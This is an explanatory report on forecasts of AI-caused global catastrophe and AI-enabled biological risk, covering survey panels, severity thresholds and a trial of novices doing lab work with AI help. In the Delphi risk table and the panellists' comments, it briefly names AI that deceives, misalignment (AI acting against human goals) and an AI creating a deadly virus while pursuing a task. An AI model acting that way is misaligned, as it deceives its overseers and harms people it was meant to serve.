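In the panel's forecasts, rapid AI progress multiplies the risk by five for 2050 and 2100, and by more than twelve for 2030. Both optimists and pessimists said this was mainly because faster progress leaves governments and everyone else less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to come first and frighten governments into acting.

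The fall from 12% in 2022 to 5% in 2026 does not seem to mean that experts have become less worried about AI. The two figures come from different people in different professions, and a panel with many economists might well have given a lower figure in 2022 too. The two groups' medians for 2030 are also almost the same (0.35% and 0.3%), even though the 2026 panel was forecasting less than five years ahead and the tournament's experts more than eight.

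It is harder to say whether experts and superforecasters still disagree about AI catastrophe, because the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the ninth wave reports the superforecasters' medians for several questions but not for that one. On the speed of AI progress, at least, the old pattern no longer holds. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in the eighth wave the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, while the median expert said 2030. Since 2025 superforecasters had also raised their expectations of AI's impact on society by 2040 about twice as much as experts had, though they started lower and still expected slightly less impact.

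### AI's share of the risk, and smaller disasters

In the ninth wave, the median expert gave a 15% chance that a global catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 if AI progresses rapidly. That figure covers all causes, including AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute divided each respondent's figure for AI by their total, and the median share was 67% in the rapid scenario and roughly 30% in the slow one.

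These shares depend on what counts as AI directly causing a catastrophe, which is what the panel was asked about. If a government fires nuclear missiles because an AI warning system reported an attack that wasn't happening, one forecaster might attribute the catastrophe to AI and another to nuclear weapons. Panellists who gave AI a large share argued that it was becoming so entangled with every other danger that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it. Those who gave it a small share considered the other dangers substantial in their own right. The panellists may disagree partly about how to label the same futures rather than how likely they are.

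The panel also estimated the chance of a much smaller disaster, in which an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62% and the median superforecaster 70%, compared with 35% for the public. Both expert groups gave even odds that such an event, if it happens, would come by 2035. They most often expected the cause to be errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or cyberattacks.

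Here the superforecasters were the more pessimistic group, the reverse of 2022. If their view of global catastrophe has not changed much since then, they expect AI to do serious harm but doubt that the harm would grow to hundreds of millions of deaths.

### What "slow" and "rapid" mean

The two scenarios describe what AI can do by the end of 2030, whether or not people use it. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would have taken an experienced person eight hours in 2025. It can write a good literature review, but it rarely finds workable new solutions to difficult problems. A household robot can make coffee and load a dishwasher, but more slowly than most people. In the rapid scenario, AI is better than any human software engineer, writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, and develops new cancer treatments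 by itself. A moderate scenario lies between them.

When the panel's first results came out in November 2025, critics objected that even the slow scenario required a lot of progress and that panellists could not choose anything slower. One of the organisers replied that panellists choose the scenario that matches best, so the slow one also covers slower progress. Some panellists objected instead that AI had already reached the slow scenario.

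A different objection led to a correction. The organisers had asked panellists to predict what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario was the best match. The average expert's answers were 23% for rapid and 28% for slow, and the Forecasting Research Institute presented these figures as the chance that each scenario would occur. But a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Someone who predicts that a candidate will get 55% of the vote is not giving that candidate a 55% chance of winning.

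Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that AI progress will be so obviously rapid that every panellist votes for "rapid", and a 40% chance that none will. The most likely vote share is 100% and the average share is 60%, and it isn't obvious which to report. A second forecaster might be certain that progress will be moderate but expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid anyway, and so answer 23% while giving the rapid scenario no chance. The share that forecasters predict is sure to match their probability of rapid progress only if they report the average share and always expect a unanimous panel, and panels are rarely unanimous.

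In December 2025 the institute changed its wording to describe the figures as predicted shares of the panel. The mistake does not affect the catastrophe forecasts within each scenario, but combining them into an overall risk requires a probability of rapid progress, and 23% isn't one. The experts' direct answer of 5% avoids this problem.

### How the forecasters have done so far

The main reason to give superforecasters' predictions extra weight is their record of accuracy. But they were only about as accurate as the experts on the tournament's short-range questions, which weakens the case for preferring their 2.13% estimate to the experts' 12%. This doesn't strengthen the case for the experts' estimate much, since the experts did no better.

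The tournament's questions covered climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics as well as AI, so a forecaster's overall accuracy is weak evidence of their accuracy on AI. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts about AI from the previous 18 months with what had happened by October 2026. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies had slightly overestimated it.

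| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most of the LEAP panel) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above the panel's average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
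| Share of work tasks done with AI's help by the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Year in which AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (AI researchers surveyed in December 2024) | 2026 |

The forecast in the last row is the most striking, because it came from over 1,000 researchers who had published at top AI conferences and was wrong by almost three decades. Murphy and colleagues found that LEAP's experts made the same error, though a less extreme one. Their median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

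Todd is on the LEAP panel and has long argued that AI might advance quickly, so the choice of questions may favour that view. Still, the list includes some forecasts that don't support it. Todd predicted that the leading AI companies would have $225 billion of revenue by the end of 2026, which now looks too high. Most forecasters underestimated what AI could do, but they were right that it would not yet have had large effects on economic growth or employment.

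Some people who worry a lot about AI have a better record. Epoch AI, a research group, analysed 421 people's predictions about AI in 2025. Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that machines better than humans at every task would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. Their median prediction for the best FrontierMath score at the end of that year was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Their predictions were too low on a cybersecurity test (62% predicted, 82% actual) and somewhat too high on a programming test (88% predicted, 80.9% actual). They also expected three leading AI companies to reach $16 billion in yearly revenue, about half the actual figure. These results show that worried people can forecast AI progress well, but not that worry improved their forecasts. Those in the group who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as those who expected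 them later.

### Why this says little about 2100

The errors about AI progress matter for the risk of catastrophe because the experts gave different risks for slow and rapid progress. In LEAP's slow scenario, AI rarely finds new solutions to hard problems, but Todd notes that by October 2026 it had solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics. Even if robots are still behind, the slow scenario now describes 2030 poorly, so the 2% risk the experts gave for it deserves less weight. Anyone who trusts their conditional forecasts should therefore move towards the 10% they gave for rapid progress.

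But being wrong about speed gives no reason to go above 10%, because that figure already assumes rapid progress. The superforecasters' 2.13% from 2022 probably needs a bigger correction, since it came from people who underestimated AI the most. If their answers about AGI by 2070 are any guide, though, they would still have given a much lower figure than the experts. (AGI in 2030 would leave forty more years of the century for something to go wrong, so they might go higher than those answers suggest.)

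The misses also count for less than the same number of unrelated mistakes would. Benchmark scores and revenue both depend on how fast AI improves, so a forecaster who misjudges that will get several questions wrong at once. Todd traces much of the error to a single uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue.

More fundamentally, forecasts of catastrophe get almost no feedback from years without one. Suppose you start out thinking that the superforecasters and the AI experts of 2022 are equally likely to be right, and no AI catastrophe happens by 2030. The superforecasters gave that a probability of 99.99% and the experts 99.65%, so the evidence favours the superforecasters by a ratio of:

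0.9999 / 0.9965 ≈ 1.003

That raises your confidence in the superforecasters from 50% to 50.1%. Based on the two groups' forecasts for 2050 (0.73% and 5%), reaching that date without a catastrophe would raise it to only about 51%, even though their estimates for 2100 differ by a factor of more than five.

Evidence about forecasting in general does not fill the gap either. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions from four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. They also looked ahead by hours to years, not decades. The catastrophe questions in LEAP are also conditional. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says it remains to be seen how well AI forecasters do on conditional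 questions, and the same doubt applies to human forecasters.

In July 2026 an AI model matched superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's test of forecasting skill. In September the institute asked four leading models for the chance of an AI-caused global catastrophe. Their median was 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100, which is more than double the figure from LEAP's experts and nearly six times superforecasters' 2022 estimate. Their individual estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. The models had probably been exposed to many of the human forecasts, so their median is not an independent estimate.

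## Severity: how the definition of catastrophe changes the estimate

In spring 2026, the median expert on the LEAP forecasting panel gave a 0.3% chance that AI would cause a global catastrophe by 2030. About six months earlier, a Delphi panel of AI risk specialists, convened by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, gave a 21.5% chance of "catastrophic" harm by 2030 from a single type of AI risk. The different definitions of catastrophe could explain most of this gap, but not all of it. For LEAP, a catastrophe means more than 800 million deaths, while in the Delphi study $100 billion in losses is enough.

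### Severity and probability

Nobody can estimate the probability of a "catastrophe" without first deciding how severe an outcome must be to count as one. Raising that threshold should lower the probability, because every event that kills 800 million people also meets a threshold of one million deaths.

Saeri and colleagues asked about the whole range of severity. For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that the risk might cause by late 2030. Someone might give 5 points to "negligible", 10 to "minor", 35 to "substantial", 30 to "severe" and 20 to "catastrophic". Numbering the levels from 1 to 5 gives that person's mean severity:

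0.05 × 1 + 0.10 × 2 + 0.35 × 3 + 0.30 × 4 + 0.20 × 5 = 3.5

An expert who split the points evenly between "substantial" and "severe" would also have a mean of 3.5 but see no chance of catastrophe. The mean counts the step from "severe" to "catastrophic" the same as the step from "negligible" to "minor", so it gives little information about the worst outcomes.

### The panel

The panel had 272 members from 37 countries. The organisers emailed people from a database of researchers and conference attendees, asked participants to nominate colleagues, approached others through professional networks, and posted a nomination form online. They could track responses only from people in the database or nominated by colleagues. Of these 826 people, 163 (20%) completed the survey. The other 109 panel members (40%) presumably came through the networks or nominated themselves.

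Members needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance. Of those who gave an employer, 45% worked at universities and 4% at leading AI companies. About 79% of those who gave a region were in North America or Europe.

The 24 risks came from an earlier MIT project that sorted 1,725 risks from 74 existing lists into categories ranging from toxic content to AI systems pursuing their own goals. Experts rated only risks in their own fields, so each estimate comes from only some of the 272 experts, between 34 for environmental harm and 163 for lack of transparency.

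### What each level means

Saeri and colleagues described each level for ten kinds of harm. Three of them show how the scale works:

| Level | Deaths and injuries | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most slight irregularities |
| Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
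| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

An event counts as "catastrophic" if it reaches the top level in any one column. A disaster that killed 900,000 people but did no other damage would be "severe", while one that killed nobody but cost $100 billion would be "catastrophic". That sum is less than a thousandth of the world's annual economic output.

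The death thresholds also rise faster than the dollar thresholds towards the top of the scale. The "severe" level starts at about 100 deaths or $100 million, which equates one death with $1 million. The "catastrophic" level starts at one million deaths or $100 billion, which equates one death with only $100,000. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not match across kinds of harm, and suggest that authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

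The financial threshold was originally $10 billion. The organisers raised it after testing the survey on six experts, because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. They did not change the "severe" level, so a loss of $50 billion fits no level, and one panellist asked which one to choose for it.

### The results

Experts considered two scenarios. Under "business as usual", companies and governments carry on as before and add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. The mean probabilities of catastrophic harm by late 2030 include:

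| Risk | Raters | Business as usual (95% interval) | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities: AI that can deceive, design weapons or hack well enough to cause mass harm | 120 | 21.5% (16.9% to 26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks: people using AI to attack others | 84 | 21.0% (15.1% to 27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralisation: AI concentrating wealth and power in a few hands | 80 | 18.0% (12.1% to 24.8%) | 11% |
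| Misalignment: AI acting against human goals or values | 125 | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics: companies or states racing and releasing unsafe AI | 68 | 16.6% (12.0% to 21.6%) | 7% |
| False information: AI spreading errors unintentionally | 71 | 12.8% (8.9% to 18.1%) | 5% to 10% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. With mitigations, only five stayed above 10%: the top three in the table, plus environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%). None of the 24 fell below 5%.

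The intervals indicate how much each mean might have changed with a different sample of similar experts. They do not account for the possibility that such experts are all wrong in the same direction. The intervals also overlap so much that the order of the risks is uncertain, and the one for false information extends below 10%, so the count of 18 is also uncertain. Saeri and colleagues chose 10% only as a convenient reference point, and warn that slightly different definitions of the levels could move some risks across it.

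False information is among the five risks with the highest mean severity and misalignment is not, even though misalignment has the higher chance of catastrophe. Experts must therefore have put more weight on both milder outcomes and the worst one for misalignment than for false information. A government that wanted to reduce typical harm would set different priorities from one that wanted to prevent disasters, even if both used the same survey.

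### The effect of mitigations

The largest falls were ten percentage points for dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics, nine for weapons and cyberattacks, and eight for misalignment. This is partly because a risk that starts at 21% has further to fall than one that starts at 12%. Proportionally, competitive dynamics fell by nearly 60% and power centralisation by only about 40%. Two experts' written comments may explain this difference. One thought AI companies could easily slow their race, for example by forming a joint insurance company and policing each other through it. Another argued that power centralisation would persist because the companies that develop AI are also the best placed to profit from it.

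These falls are weak evidence about what any actual policy would achieve. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of the mitigations short, so one expert may have imagined voluntary safety testing and another strict regulation. Also, anyone who answers the same question twice, once with mitigations and once without, knows which answer ought to be lower. One panellist wondered whether people just subtract a round number, such as five or ten points.

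### Why the 24 figures cannot be added

Eighteen probabilities of at least 10% add up to at least 180%, which is impossible for the chance that at least one catastrophe happens. If the 18 risks were independent, that chance would be at least:

1 − 0.9^18 ≈ 85%

If the risks always struck together, the probability of at least one occurring could be as low as 21.5%, the highest figure for any single risk. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for this combined probability, and they expect the risks to be correlated. That is probably right, since faster AI progress would make many of the risks worse at once.

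Several of the survey's 24 risks are causes of other risks on the list rather than separate harms. One expert gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe because it leads to racing and unsafe deployment, which the survey lists separately. Another gave lack of transparency a low probability because its consequences already appear under other risks. Both approaches are reasonable, but the first counts the same disaster several times.

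### Catastrophe by accumulation

The University of Queensland (2026) announcement listed mass deaths, financial losses and the global collapse of democracy, any of which would count as catastrophic. The comments show that at least some panellists reached the catastrophic level through financial losses, without imagining a single dramatic event. One wrote that cyberattacks already do more damage each year than the catastrophic level requires. Other comments put the threshold at $20 billion a year, or $100 billion over the five-year forecast.

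On this reading, a steady rise in ordinary crime could count as a catastrophe. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion of losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025. In LEAP's ninth wave, the median expert expected $31 billion in 2026, $50 billion in 2028 and $70 billion in 2031 if AI progresses rapidly. If losses rose in a straight line between those years, they would exceed the 2025 figure by a total of more than $130 billion from 2026 to 2030. That would be catastrophic if the whole increase were attributed to AI. In the slow scenario, the total would be about $66 billion, which falls in the gap between two severity levels.

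One panellist objected to the scale because a $100 billion loss could happen in a future that is otherwise going very well. For example, a million software engineers who earned $100,000 each would together lose that much if they were out of work for a year.

Other panellists had something worse in mind. One described an AI system that runs laboratory experiments, creates a virus while trying to solve a human problem, and kills everyone when the virus leaks. But another rated disinformation mainly by its effect on elections. The survey did not record which harm each expert had in mind, so it is impossible to say how much of the 21.5% is for mass death.

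This affects how alarming the results are. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a web page about the study, says that most established risk management frameworks would call a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years "intolerable". Saeri and colleagues' sources for this include safety guidelines from US agencies that manage dams. The comparison would fit if the panel had given a 10% chance of a million deaths, but it fits much less well for scams and lost wages that add up to $100 billion.

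### Side by side with the forecasting panel

The median expert in LEAP's ninth wave gave a 62% chance by 2050 to the smaller disaster, defined as at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The Forecasting Research Institute calls this a "major harm event", but Saeri and colleagues would count the same financial loss as catastrophic. The median expert gave a 25% chance that the disaster, if it happens, will come by 2031. Multiplying the two medians gives about a 15.5% chance by 2031, which is a rough estimate because they come from different questions.

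| Panel and term | What has to happen | By | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP, "major harm event" | AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2031 | About 15.5% |
| Delphi, "catastrophic" | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable harm, from dangerous capabilities alone | Late 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |
| LEAP, "global catastrophe" | AI kills over a tenth of humanity within five years | 2030 | 0.3% (median) |
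| 2022 tournament, "extinction" | AI reduces the world's population to below 5,000 | 2030 | 0.02% (median) |

The two LEAP rows come from the same panel in the same month, so the choice of experts cannot explain the difference between them. Raising the threshold from a major harm event to the death of a tenth of humanity lowers the estimate by a factor of about 52.

For deaths and money, the Delphi threshold lies between LEAP's two. If LEAP's experts estimated the chance of an AI-driven event that kills a million people or costs $100 billion, consistent answers would be somewhere between 0.3% and 15.5%. The gap between the panels therefore splits into a part that the thresholds could explain and a part that they can't:

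21.5 / 0.3 = (15.5 / 0.3) × (21.5 / 15.5) ≈ 52 × 1.4 ≈ 72

The difference in thresholds explains at most a factor of 52, and only if nearly every major harm event that LEAP's experts expect would also meet the Delphi threshold. This is unlikely, because a faulty hospital system or a single plane crash could kill 50 people. If disasters that meet the Delphi threshold account for only a quarter of the 15.5%, the thresholds explain a factor of about 13, leaving a factor of 5.5 unexplained. The unexplained factor is probably larger still, because the 21.5% covers only one of 24 risks, while LEAP's question covered everything AI might do.

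### What could explain the rest

Some of the remainder may come from harms that LEAP's two questions leave out. An authoritarian regime that AI made permanent would count as catastrophic in the Delphi study even if it killed nobody. In LEAP's rapid scenario, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. That would fall short of a global collapse of democracy, but the forecast suggests that LEAP's experts consider political disasters far more likely than the death of a tenth of humanity.

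Accumulated losses probably add more, because LEAP's experts were estimating the chance of an event, and years of fraud are not obviously one event.

The choice of average also matters, because the Delphi figures are means and LEAP's are medians. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the mean answers about extinction were two to three times the medians. A similar ratio here would more than cover the minimum remainder of 1.4, and would cover about half of a remainder of 5.5.

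Finally, as Saeri and colleagues caution, a panel of partly self-nominated specialists may be more worried, especially about their own fields. Another question partly tests whether specialists worry more about their own fields, because it let every panellist choose from all 24 risks when naming up to three that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 27%, and dangerous capabilities were among the top five, with 22%, so concern about these risks extends beyond the people who study them. Overreliance on AI came eighth in this vote but twentieth when its own specialists rated severity, so specialists don't always give the more alarming view. However, the vote can't be used to judge whether 21.5% is too high.

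Saeri and colleagues describe their results as broadly consistent with forecasting platforms, to within an order of magnitude. That is a loose standard, since estimates of 2% and 20% would count as consistent. Given how they recruited the panel, its members are probably more worried than LEAP's, but the published figures can't show by how much.

Having the same people forecast several thresholds would be more informative, including one million deaths without financial damage as an alternative criterion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) uses AI models to forecast many levels of severity at once, partly because human panellists get tired of long questionnaires.

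## Biological catastrophe made more likely by AI

In the 2025 study of biological risk, the median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched top virologists on a troubleshooting test, which it soon did. But when 153 novices attempted real laboratory work that summer, those with AI completed the full set of tasks no more often than those without it. After learning this, a second group of forecasters lowered their median estimate from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small revision was reasonable because the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit and the models it tested are now more than a year old.

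These figures are for biology alone, whereas the Delphi panel's 21% for weapons and cyberattacks covers every way of using AI to attack people.

### AI that advises, designs or runs experiments

Laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks could cause an epidemic without AI, so AI-enabled biological risk is only the chance that AI adds. If the yearly chance were 0.3% without AI and 0.5% with it, the AI-enabled risk would be 0.2 percentage points.

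How much of the biological work AI can do depends on the type of system. A chatbot gives advice, but a person must judge that advice and carry out the experiments. A biological design model proposes new proteins or genomes, which somebody must then make and test. Scientists have already used AI to produce new viruses, and Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, treats this as a reason to build defences now. AI agents can also plan the experiments and operate the equipment. The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, warns in its briefing *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that agents may increasingly coordinate several design tools and automated laboratories in one process.

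Early versions of such agents already exist. Scientists at Shanghai Jiao Tong University built AutoDNA, a laboratory in which AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into experiments. Turner (2026) points out in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* that people still built the laboratory, prepared its supplies, dealt with some breakdowns and interpreted some results. The scientists did not measure how much the system would help a novice.

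The forecasts below are almost entirely about AI that advises people. No published survey seems to give a probability for an epidemic in which AI agents directed the laboratory work. The closest source is a set of interviews with 21 experts, held in late 2025 by NTI, a nonprofit concerned with nuclear and biological threats. According to NTI's *Risky Business*, automated laboratories are removing the need for years of hands-on training. But the predictions published from the interviews are about what AI will be able to do within three years, not how likely an epidemic is.

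### The forecasts of 2022 and 2025

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 included questions on natural diseases and biotechnology. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that superforecasters generally gave lower probabilities of biological catastrophe and extinction than biological risk specialists did. The exception was a global catastrophe from a natural pathogen, to which superforecasters gave a 1% probability and specialists 0.85%. The two groups therefore disagreed mainly about the risks from what people might do with biology.

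*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) was the first large attempt to connect such forecasts to specific AI abilities. In the study, 46 experts and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance of an epidemic in 2028, first with no assumption about AI and then under thirteen assumptions about what large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, could do. Of the experts, 59% knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology, 24% only biosecurity and 17% only laboratory biology. The superforecasters' answers were similar to the experts'.

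Some of the rise from 0.3% to 1.5% probably has little to do with the troubleshooting test. Anyone told to assume that AI would match top virologists by early 2026 might also conclude that AI was advancing quickly in general and would have other dangerous abilities by 2028.

In the same study, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make an influenza virus. This is slightly lower than the 1.5% for a high score on a test, although giving millions of people the ability to make a virus should be far more dangerous. With only 46 experts the difference may be noise, but it suggests that they meant "several times higher" rather than a precise figure.

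Besides matching the virologists, AI probably met another condition years earlier than most experts expected, which was strong performance on long written questions about biological threats. Even so, when the institute surveyed a different group of experts and superforecasters some months later, their median was again 0.3%, not 1.5%. People evidently respond less to a real test result than their answers to a hypothetical question would suggest, which is a good reason not to quote 1.5% as experts' current estimate.

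The study also asked about safeguards. Experts considered a combination in which AI companies keep the weights of their best models private and make their safety restrictions hard to bypass, while the law requires companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. In the scenario where half of non-experts could make influenza, this combination reduced the risk from 1.25% to 0.4%. It would remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI had added:

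(1.25 − 0.4) / (1.25 − 0.3) ≈ 89%

This is the study's most encouraging result, but it applies to stricter rules than the current ones. Some developers publish the weights of capable models, and users can then remove the restrictions.

### From one year to ten

If the risk of an epidemic is p in every year, the chance of at least one in ten years is 1 − (1 − p)^10. For a yearly risk of 0.3%, that is about 3%.

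| Assumption | Yearly risk | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the test | 1.5% | 14% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza | 1.25% | 12% |
| The same, with the safeguards | 0.4% | 4% |

The formula assumes that the risk is the same every year and that a year without an epidemic does not change the next year's risk. Neither assumption is likely to be exactly true. The experts forecast the risk only for 2028, and by 2037 both AI and the defences against it will probably be much better. Years without an epidemic would also be some evidence that the risk was lower than the experts thought. For example, someone who thinks the yearly risk is equally likely to be zero or 3% has an average estimate of 1.5%, but should put the ten-year risk at 13%, not the 14% the formula gives. This correction matters much less than the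 changes in AI.

An epidemic with 100,000 deaths would also be far smaller than a global catastrophe, which requires more than 800 million deaths. Even COVID-19, which killed millions, fell far short of that. The 14% is therefore not directly comparable to the LEAP panel's estimates for global catastrophe.

### A model of a lone attacker

A different approach is to split an attack into stages and estimate each one. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, does this for attacks by one person or a very small group. In simplified form, the model is:

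yearly risk = people able to attack × chance that each tries in a given year × chance that an attempt starts an epidemic

Righetti estimates that about 89,000 people could currently make a suitable virus without being stopped, and that an attack would start an epidemic 20% of the time. To arrive at the model's yearly risk of 0.15%, about one in 12 million of these people would have to try each year:

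89,000 × 1/12,000,000 × 0.2 ≈ 0.15%

Now suppose AI enables an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus like influenza and also helps people plan the attack. The number of capable people rises to about 981,000, and the yearly risk to about 1%:

981,000 × 1/19,000,000 × 0.2 ≈ 1%

So AI multiplies the number of capable people by eleven but the risk by only seven, because most of the people it adds are not trained laboratory biologists, and Righetti expects them to be less likely to try.

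The weakest part of the model is its estimate of how likely someone is to attempt an attack. Biological attacks have been very rare, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that experts on them lack the decades of incident records available to experts on cyberattacks. If one in two million people would attempt an attack rather than one in 19 million, the risk would be almost ten times as high. Righetti's 90% interval for the scenario with AI runs from 0.15% to 13%.

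Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their medians were somewhat lower, at 0.1% a year without the AI help and 0.6% with it. The reviewers were working from Righetti's framework, so their estimates support the model less strongly than independent estimates would. Righetti also co-authored the 2025 forecasting study, so its similar results aren't fully independent either.

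The two sets of figures are also hard to reconcile. Righetti's 0.15% covers only lone attackers, while the experts' 0.3% covers every human cause. If both were right, lone attackers would account for half of the total risk, as much as laboratory accidents, governments and organised groups combined. More likely, estimates this small are too rough to compare so closely.

In Righetti's model, expected deaths would rise from 14,000 to 50,000 a year if AI helped attackers identify new viruses that could cause an epidemic, or spread secret information about existing ones. This is one researcher's rough estimate, not a survey result.

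### The trial with 153 novices

Researchers can test the threshold in Righetti's model, at least approximately. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran from June to August 2025. It had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to a group that could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their usual safety filters. The other 76 could use only the internet.

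Participants worked alone in a well-equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. They had objectives but no instructions, so they had to choose their own methods and materials. Three core tasks represented the process of making a virus, but the trial used a harmless one. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

Four people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five people without it (6.6%). With one more success among the AI users and one fewer in the other group, the AI users would have done better. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubled it. At the upper end, AI would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 17%, an increase of more than ten percentage points. The trial therefore can't quite rule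 out an effect of the size in Righetti's model, even on these easier tasks.

Hong and colleagues had expected far more participants to succeed. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds.

Other results suggest AI helped a little. On the easiest core task, 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

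Both groups of participants named YouTube as their most helpful resource. AI users found AI less helpful in week eight than in week two, while those without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them.

### What forecasters expected

While the trial was under way or its results were still secret, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, compare the median forecasts with the outcome:

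| Group | Success without AI | Success with AI | Error without AI | Error with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2 points too high | 11 points too high |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% | 23 points too high | 35 points too high |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 5 points too high | 22 points too high |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | | |

The remaining 30 forecasters were biosecurity experts, and their median forecasts fell between the other two groups'. The virologists were the least accurate on both questions, perhaps because people who do laboratory work daily forget how hard it was to learn.

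The superforecasters' predictions in the table were more accurate than the virologists' mainly because superforecasters knew that novices would struggle with or without AI. They didn't predict AI's effect better. Superforecasters expected AI to double the success rate, while virologists expected it to raise the rate by only a third. Hong and colleagues' combined analysis of the three core tasks gave a best estimate of a 1.32-fold success rate with AI, which is almost exactly what the virologists' medians imply. The groups were small, and Parry and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between them.

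Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters learned the results and answered again. They estimated the chance that an accident or attack would cause an outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 who had predicted the trial most accurately, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

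Forecasters had expected about five times as many AI users to succeed as did, yet they cut their estimate of the risk by only a third. That may be reasonable, because much of the risk doesn't depend on novices. Governments and professional laboratories could also start an epidemic, and the AI models of 2028 will be far better than those of 2025. Forecasters also disagreed widely around the medians. In the first survey, a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or lower, and another quarter put it at least 200 times higher, at 1% or more.

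The forecasters also said how the results of a repeat trial in 2026 would change their risk estimates. If 25% of people with AI and 5% of people without it completed the core tasks, their median risk estimate would rise to 0.7%. If half of the participants succeeded, it would be 1.3%. They considered such results unlikely, and expected success rates with AI of 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. They may have overcorrected, having just learned that their first forecasts were too high.

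### What the evidence of 2026 adds

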